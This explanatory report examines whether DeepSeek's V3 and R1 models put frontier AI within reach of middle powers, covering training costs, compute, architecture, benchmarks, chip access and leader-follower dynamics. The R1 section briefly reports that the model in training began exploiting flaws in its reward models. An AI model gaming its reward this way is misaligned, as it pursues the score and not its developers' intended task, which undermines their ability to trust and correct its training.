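# Whether DeepSeek showed frontier AI to be within reach of middle powers

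## The claim that DeepSeek put frontier AI within reach of smaller countries

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a similar model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and use it commercially. A month earlier, the company had put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, counting only the final run that produced the released model. On 27 January investors sold technology shares around the world. Nvidia, the American designer of the chips on which most AI models run, fell by just under 17% and lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street, according to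 the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

### The claim and the early dissent

Investors were worried about the demand for chips. Many commentators went further and concluded that frontier AI was now within reach of smaller countries. *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment*, in The Diplomat, made this claim most plainly. It argued that a Chinese firm with few chips, and weaker ones than its rivals had, had caught up with the best American models within months by improving its algorithms, and had published its methods. It concluded that the game was "no longer reserved for deep-pocketed players with chip stockpiles", and that "more small players and middle powers" would join in.

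Commentators soon applied the argument to Europe and Australia. David Kirichenko, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), told European readers that huge sums might not be necessary, since a second mover can reproduce a pioneer's work for a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. ANU Reporter's *DeepSeek is rewriting the AI playbook* argued that Australia could go "toe-to-toe with the Silicon Valleys of the world" if it gave its researchers more money and institutional support.

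India's government took up the idea within days. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had been defending a $1.25 billion AI programme against critics who thought it too small. "You have seen what DeepSeek has done?" he asked. "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model" (Vengattil and Mandayam, Reuters). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on an earlier visit to India that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with his company at training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, though he added that Indians should try anyway. NITI Aayog (2025), the government's think tank, wrote that DeepSeek had "shattered" the paradigm in which large budgets secured the lead.

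On 30 January the ministry announced a pool of 18,693 AI chips. *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (Press Information Bureau, 2025) put this at about nine times what DeepSeek had, and promised several Indian foundation models within eight to ten months. The comparison was poor because it counted only the 2,000 chips DeepSeek used in a single training run, not all the chips the company could use, and because researchers, students and start-ups would have to share the Indian pool. By 2026 the programme had produced models such as Sarvam, which works in Indian languages for health and education. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes India's aim as relevance in deployment "rather than parity at the frontier".

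Some writers doubted the conclusion from the start. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney expected American laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's techniques within weeks, and thought Australia and similar countries were unlikely to produce the most capable models. It said DeepSeek had created a "global perception" of lower barriers to entry, and that middle powers would do better to encourage firms that build applications on advanced models.

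Huw Roberts made a related case in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Western companies had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques. They could probably learn the rest from its published models and apply it with far more computing power. The $5.6 million figure also left out the costs of hardware, labour and experimentation, and DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge. Roberts was writing about China's chances against the United States, but the reasoning applies to anyone trying to catch up, because the leader can also use a published efficiency gain and has more chips to use it on.

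The two camps disagreed less about DeepSeek than about what would happen next. The Diplomat's evidence was that one firm had caught up. The doubters asked who would be ahead once everyone had read the same papers. Both could be right, but explaining how requires defining the terms more precisely.

### Frontier, middle power, open-weight model

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given date. It moves, so saying that a country has reached it means little without the date. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A country that did so would have a model at the level of the 2023 frontier.

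"Middle power" has no settled meaning in international relations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but carries weight in how others deploy and regulate AI. This would settle the question by definition, because a country that produced a frontier developer would no longer count as a middle power. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer, in the paper's sense, if a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026, a threshold taken from California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though outside estimates put both below the threshold.

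A definition of "middle power" that excludes any country with a frontier model suits a survey of how governments regulate models built elsewhere. But it would make the claim about DeepSeek false by definition, because a middle power that trained a frontier model would stop being one. Here the term therefore means any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, skill or industry to attempt advanced AI. South Korea, France, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all qualify, whatever their developers go on to achieve.

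Having a frontier model is also different from being able to build one. Anyone may download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes it as open-weight, a label that does not require the developer to release the training data or code. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. Vaishnaw proposed to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, and there was no technical obstacle to doing so. Hosting it would have given India the use of a model close to the frontier of January 2025, but would not have shown that India could train one.

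### Three claims in one

With the terms fixed, the January 2025 claim comes apart into three, which its supporters seldom distinguished:

1. Matching: a middle power can build a model close to the frontier of the day.
2. Keeping pace: it can stay close as the frontier moves.
3. Leading: it can build the most capable model in the world.

Matching the frontier requires the least evidence. One model would be enough if a developer in the country trained it from scratch, rather than adapting someone else's weights, and it scored close to the best models of the same month on tests that outsiders chose and ran. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder case, because a country that matches the frontier this way has shown that it can copy a level someone else had to reach first. The developer must also be from a middle power. DeepSeek is Chinese, so its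 success is evidence about South Korea or France only if a Korean or French team can obtain comparable chips, engineers and money.

Keeping pace is a claim about a series of models, and it is measured by lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. If an American model first passes some test in March and a Korean one passes it in November, the lag is eight months. A lag that stays short over several generations would be evidence of keeping pace. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its proposed measures of national power, which count a state's frontier models in the newest generation separately from those in the last three.

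Woodward and Rogoyski think that a determined state "can always build last year's model" but that almost no one can keep pace with the leaders. By their figures, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve, while the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. These figures allow a rough calculation of how a state would fare if it matched the frontier once and then spent the same sum on each later run.

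After two years the requirement has halved three times, so the state's budget buys what eight times as much would have bought at the start. The leaders have the same methods and about 5.8 times the budget (2.4 × 2.4), which puts them at roughly 46 times the starting level. At those rates they passed the state's present level after about thirteen months, so the state is eleven months behind. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate Woodward and Rogoyski give for the period since 2020, the state is thirteen months behind, and in both cases the lag keeps growing.

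This simple calculation leaves out some factors. Cheaper chips and distillation from the leaders' models would shorten the lag somewhat, and the lag would lengthen if the leaders kept some of their methods secret. But the calculation does show how a country could match the frontier one year and then fall behind, even if it did nothing worse than before.

To lead, a middle power would need a model that comes first in independent tests and stays there for longer than the few weeks that may separate one release from the next. Little in the January 2025 commentary suggests that a middle power could do this. Kirichenko's point about second movers even counts against it, since copying is cheap because somebody else has paid for the discovery. Vaishnaw came close to claiming that India could lead, though. According to Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race*, he expected India's model to compete with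 the best in the world.

Whether following the frontier is enough depends on what a country wants the model for. The question appears in the title of The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* (2025). A year-old model may serve a tax office well, but Woodward and Rogoyski regard the same delay as a weakness when defending power grids against attackers who may have this year's model.

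### Training compute

Much of the evidence on all three claims comes in units of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, explains the factor of six. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

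The word "active" matters because of a design called mixture of experts, which DeepSeek used. Such a model splits many of its parameters into groups, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for any one token, and train it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

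If all 100 billion parameters were active, the result would be ten times higher. A developer can therefore make a model larger without a proportional increase in training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a seventy-fifth of the threshold in California's law.

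The formula counts the training of one model and nothing before it. The European Commission (2025) accepts a similar limit in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which let developers leave out exploratory research, failed experiments in generating training data, and the training of any parent model from which they distilled the new one. Two developers may therefore report the same training compute even if one used far more overall, and the one that used less may have relied on the other's work. Similarly, draft agreements that would cap training compute in FLOP would limit the training run but not the knowledge that goes into it.

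### The nonproliferation bargain

In a nonproliferation bargain, some states forgo a technology in return for benefits, security or restraint by the states that have it. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A bargain is harder to reach when more states can build the technology, because each of them needs a reason to abstain and must accept some form of checking. If even one capable state stays outside, the others may reconsider. States that could not have built the technology anyway give up little by promising not to, so the hard negotiations are with those that could.

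## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what the reported $5.6 million paid for

The $5.6 million figure for V3 comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its chips had spent on the final training run and multiplied them by $2, an assumed hourly rent per chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

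| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Pre-training took about 96% of V3's GPU hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

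V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

A rule-of-thumb estimate of 222 billion operations per token puts DeepSeek-V3's training at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in California's law. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's own engineers, gives about 250 billion operations per token, which would raise the total to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

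DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which is about what one would expect, although some commentators doubted that it had reported its training honestly. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours using general formulas for models of V3's size. It estimated the cost at only $2.9 million, against the reported $5.6 million, because it assumed a much lower price for computing. The hours are therefore better evidence than the dollar figures, which depend on the assumed rental price.

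The usual comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported that training it took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That is eleven times V3's total, on a better chip, and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) judged V3 at least as good as Llama and roughly eleven times as efficient to train. They warn that the chips differed and that several changes in method contributed at once.

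### Where the savings came from

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Each V3 layer that uses it has 257 experts, one of which processes every token. A router scores how well the token matches each of the other 256 and sends it to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the results from all nine, weighting those eight by their scores. As a result, each token uses about 5.5% of V3's 671 billion parameters.

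Using only some of its parameters for each token saves V3 a great deal of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 405B, nearly ten times as many as for V3. That is close to the elevenfold difference in chip-hours, which suggests that V3 needed fewer chip-hours mostly because it has fewer active parameters. The design does not save memory in the same way, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

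It also causes two problems, and DeepSeek devoted much of its engineering to solving them. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a score adjustment that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

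The other problem was moving tokens between experts on different chips. Nvidia had cut the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and without further measures, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers. They also wrote a schedule that sends data for one piece of work while the chips compute another.

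DeepSeek did not invent mixture of experts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta decided against the design and chose a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, to keep training stable. Part of the elevenfold gap therefore reflects Meta's caution. Sanderson and colleagues add that mixture of experts helps mainly in training runs above roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because routing overhead cancels more of the gain in smaller ones. A country that responds to DeepSeek by training a small model should expect less benefit from the design.

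Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model is running. To write each token, a language model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It keeps these in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The chip has to read this cache at every step, and with long texts the reading takes more time than the arithmetic. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector and stores little else.

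Zhao and colleagues report that the cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 for Llama 405B. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, the limit DeepSeek set when it tested R1, V3 would need 2.3 gigabytes and Llama 16.9. This saving had little effect on the $5.6 million, because pre-training processes existing text and needs no such cache. The smaller cache does lower the cost of serving users, and it lowered the cost of training R1, because much of that training consisted of generating long answers.

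DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, whereas developers had usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers halves the memory they occupy and, in theory, doubles the speed of the main calculations. But it risks rounding errors, because eight bits cover a narrow range. The software has to scale each group of values to fit that range, and one unusually large value can push the rest of its group towards zero.

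DeepSeek scaled the model's intermediate results in groups of 128 values, so that an outlier would distort few others. The H800 loses precision when it adds up long series of 8-bit products, so the engineers moved the running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. They kept the router, the attention calculation and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues report that nobody had trained a large open model this way before.

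### R1 and problems with checkable answers

To make R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3 as it stood after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result and programming tasks with test cases.

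DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes 16 answers. A correct one earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (ignoring the format reward), so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

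GRPO does without the second network that the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains alongside the main model. This "value model" predicts how well a half-finished answer will turn out. It is usually about as large as the main model, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation, and its predictions are poor for long answers in which the main model may later correct itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In a comparison on a small model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on its default setting but came close after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less memory and computation.

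Because a program could check the answers, DeepSeek also did not need people to write model solutions for this stage, or a separate reward model to grade the attempts. The first model this produced, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, after generating more than five million answers in training. The method only works for tasks that a program can grade. For writing and general questions, DeepSeek still used reward models, and it kept that part of the training short because the model being trained began to exploit the reward models' flaws.

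R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, first training it on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its own models.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) put the cost of all this at 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour, when Nature published it in September 2025. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself 41,000 and data preparation 5,000. The work ran on 512 chips for less than two weeks in total.

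The $294,000 reported for R1 covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on V3. Together the two models took 2.94 million chip-hours, or $5.87 million. Some readers took $294,000 for the full cost of R1. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* set the figure beside Sam Altman's remark in 2023 that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million.

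### What R1 matched

The R1 paper compares the model with the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024, which makes this a comparison with a model about a month old. A selection of the scores:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
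| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, the areas where answers are easiest to check and where DeepSeek had concentrated its training. It trailed o1 on science questions and code editing, and was far behind on factual knowledge. On SWE-bench Verified, both R1 and o1 scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had released the previous October. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that the company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

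DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's publications, because it could not easily get access to o1 from mainland China. It removed text that overlapped with the test questions from its training data, including about six million documents in mathematics alone, but conceded that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Independent evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and style. These results are good evidence that a Chinese company had come close to the frontier of January 2025, at least in reasoning and in what users liked.

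### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek never presented $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. Its report says that the sum excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see what difference it makes. The report does not mention failed runs separately, though failed experiments would count as prior research. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during the final run.

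The 8-bit trials suggest how large these exclusions may be. DeepSeek trained the larger of its two test models, which was about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly a trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues give a figure of 155 billion operations per token for V2, which would put one such run at about 4% of V3's pre-training compute. The comparison also required a second run in 16-bit arithmetic. These runs tested only one technique, and DeepSeek also had to test its router, attention design and choice of data.

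The post-training figure leaves out even more. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the answers of an early R1-series model, whose training is not included in the 5,000 GPU-hours. R1's $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open American model, describes such work in more detail. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, its developers ran four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours. That took almost 37,000 GPU-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training.

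DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' spending. The R1 paper acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately.

Outsiders disagree about how much hardware DeepSeek had in total. Its own papers describe one cluster of just over 2,000 H800s. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and had invested more than $500 million in them. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported SemiAnalysis' breakdown as 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and an unspecified number of H20s, a weaker export model, with hardware costs of $1.6 billion. heise online's *DeepSeek* gave the same $1.6 billion as the cost of the servers for 60,000 chips. Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale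 AI, put the number at 50,000 H100s, which heise online thought might be a misunderstanding of a total that included other chip models. For V3 alone, The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* found estimates from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

A newcomer would face large costs even if the lowest count of chips is right. Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 or 60,000 chips gives about $27,000 to $32,000 per chip, including its share of a server. At that price, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would cost $55 million to $65 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network for a cluster of that size costs about $9 million, more than the reported cost of the whole training run. A developer could rent instead, but it would need about 2,000 closely linked chips for two months, plus time beforehand for experiments.

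A middle power would also need people who can do this kind of work. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their training software from scratch, down to low-level instructions for moving data between chips, and the paper in Nature has nearly 200 authors. A team that started in 2025 could build on the methods DeepSeek had published and the parts of its code it had released. Zhao and colleagues argue that such engineering lets smaller teams compete with larger ones. That is true of the final training run, where others can copy a design that works, but less true of the next model, because they would have to do the experiments for it themselves.

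Data is a smaller obstacle for a team willing to work in English. DeepSeek trained V3 on web pages and e-books, mostly in English and Chinese, and R1 on about 80,000 checkable problems in the same two languages. R1 tended to use English when users wrote in other languages, so a government that wants a strong model in Korean or Arabic would have to collect more data than DeepSeek did.

### Chips, money and what carries over to a middle power

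Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been a problem for the company, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues support his account, reporting that DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek had money because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, funded the company when outside investors showed little interest.

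American export rules kept the H100 from Chinese buyers, but companies in many middle powers, such as South Korea and France, could order it. They would have had less reason to design around slow links between chips, and might have trained a model like V3 more easily. But few of them had an owner willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips before there was a product to sell, as DeepSeek's owner did if SemiAnalysis' estimate is right.

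DeepSeek also worked among other Chinese companies that had clusters like its own and engineers who knew how to use them. Zhao and colleagues name Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies with training clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, and 512 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. The few researchers credited on the Nature paper who had since left DeepSeek gave new addresses at Peking University and Tsinghua University, among other places. All these companies could also sell to a home market of 1.4 billion people.

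R1's success is therefore mainly evidence about China. For a middle power, the most useful number in DeepSeek's papers is the 2.94 million chip-hours that the final training of V3 and R1 took, because any state can compare it with the chips it has. That figure is for a team that already had the engineers, the test results and an earlier generation of models to build on.

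## The leading American labs: the same efficiency gains used at larger scale

As Huw Roberts pointed out, Western companies could use DeepSeek's published methods too, and with far more computing power. Fourteen months before R1, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explained that when every developer gets the same efficiency gain, smaller developers can build what only the leaders could build before, while the leaders can build something better.

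### The access effect and the performance effect

When training becomes more efficient, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that the same efficiency gains also raise the performance a fixed budget can achieve.

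The paper's curves have no numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, later gave a hypothetical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds 20 percentage points. Suppose a follower spends $3.3 million on a training run and a leader spends $100 million, which buys 30 times the compute at equal prices. Then someone publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient, and both adopt it.

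| | Follower ($3.3 million) | Leader ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 30% | 60% |
| After one threefold gain | 40% | 70% |
| After three threefold gains | 59% | 89% |

The first gain cuts the cost of a 60% model from $100 million to $33 million, which is still ten times the follower's budget. The follower needs slightly more than three such gains to reach 60%, and by then the leader is close to 90%. The gap stays at about 30 points throughout.

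The lag in time, however, depends on how fast methods improve. The follower reaches the leader's old score after about three years if methods improve threefold every year, and after 18 months if they improve tenfold. Rapid progress in methods can thus make a follower look close even though the leader's advantage in compute has not changed.

All this assumes constant budgets, but the leaders' budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and cite a report that training GPT-4 cost up to $100 million three years later. The example also assumes that everyone learns the new method. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's, so a leader may keep some gains to itself for a while.

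### When a follower can catch up anyway

The argument depends on extra compute continuing to improve performance. In the example, it eventually stops doing so because no score can exceed 100%. The leader reaches 100% after five threefold gains and the follower after eight, and from then on they are equal. Pilz and colleagues point to programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Returns can also flatten without reaching a ceiling, in which case the gap narrows more gradually.

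However, a ceiling on test scores is weak evidence of a ceiling on usefulness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, after which two models can score alike and still differ on harder work. Even a small advantage can also be worth a great deal where developers or their customers compete directly, as in share trading or litigation.

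For some purposes, only a fixed level of capability matters. A government that wants to translate official letters needs a model that translates well, and it gains from every fall in cost, whatever the leaders do. Dangerous capabilities spread in the same way. The largest spenders usually discover them first, and each efficiency gain lets more developers reproduce them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) goes further, presenting a model in which developers on small budgets catch up with the frontier in the long run. Secrecy at the leading companies would slow this down, but they would still catch up as long as shared progress did not stop completely.

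A follower might also make up for a thirtyfold disadvantage with better methods, but they would have to be 30 times as efficient as the leader's, and the follower would have to keep them secret, which DeepSeek did not try to do. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considered the easier case of a tenfold disadvantage and doubted that the poorer labs could invent faster, since testing ideas takes compute and the richer labs pay more for researchers. Copying helps both sides. Even a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the rival would keep improving during that time.

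Distillation is more promising for the follower. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's open-weight models, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics test, against R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% on doctoral-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% and 33.8%. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation also requires a leader who sells access to the better model, so a follower can't use it to get ahead.

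### Amodei's argument and the replies

Amodei wrote the essay days after Nvidia's shares fell, to argue that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for American export controls on chips. According to the essay, every leading lab regularly finds improvements that have the same effect as extra compute. Many are equivalent to 1.2 times the compute, some to 2 times and a few to 10 times. Amodei guessed that together they cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year.

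Anthropic had trained its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before Amodei wrote the essay, for "a few $10M's". A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost of an equally good model to a quarter. Amodei thought V3 was also weaker than the American models by about a factor of two, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits the range given for Sonnet. Amodei therefore called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", though this time a Chinese company had been the first to show the reduction.

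R1 impressed Amodei less. He argued that reinforcement learning on top of a finished model was so new that every lab was spending little on it, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model, but only until the leaders raised their spending on that stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Amodei expected companies to put every saving into better models, because those are worth so much.

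Amodei had a stake in the matter because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. The essay gives no exact cost for Sonnet, and the factor of two is Amodei's own judgement, so outsiders cannot check that V3 was on trend. Amodei also appears to have underestimated the gap in chips. He guessed that the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly had were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, nearly eight times as many. If that is right, DeepSeek did more with relatively less computing power than Amodei thought, but OpenAI also had more computing power with which to apply the same methods.

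In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader objected that Amodei had passed over R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason without worked examples. The reader quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who thought it "significantly more important than R1", and asked whether the large labs had already known that this would work. Amodei does not answer that in his essay. If the labs had not known, DeepSeek made a discovery as well as cutting costs, though it then published the discovery for everyone.

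Sanderson and colleagues instead concluded from V3 that export controls cannot entirely keep a country from building models near the frontier. Amodei could accept this, because he concedes in his essay that controls were never likely to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. His concern is the millions of chips that he expected the best systems of 2026 and 2027 to require.

### How fast methods improve

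Amodei's fourfold rate is close to other estimates. Woodward and Rogoyski use a halving time of eight months, which amounts to a factor of 2.8 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Ho collected estimates for pre-training in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Including error margins, those estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300. Ho's own best guess, which also counted post-training, was a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

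The range is so wide because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. There may be only a handful of such models, and the line has sometimes implied 30,000-fold progress a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once. One of Ho's earlier papers did this but assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold.

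The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, gives a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post estimates that after a model first reaches a given level, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of about 60 a year. At that rate, the follower in the example would trail the leader by only ten months. But a reader on LessWrong objected that the result depends largely on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The reader argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to match with less compute.

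Much of the progress may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe as much as a 3.7-fold increase. This is encouraging for newcomers, who can download the same collections.

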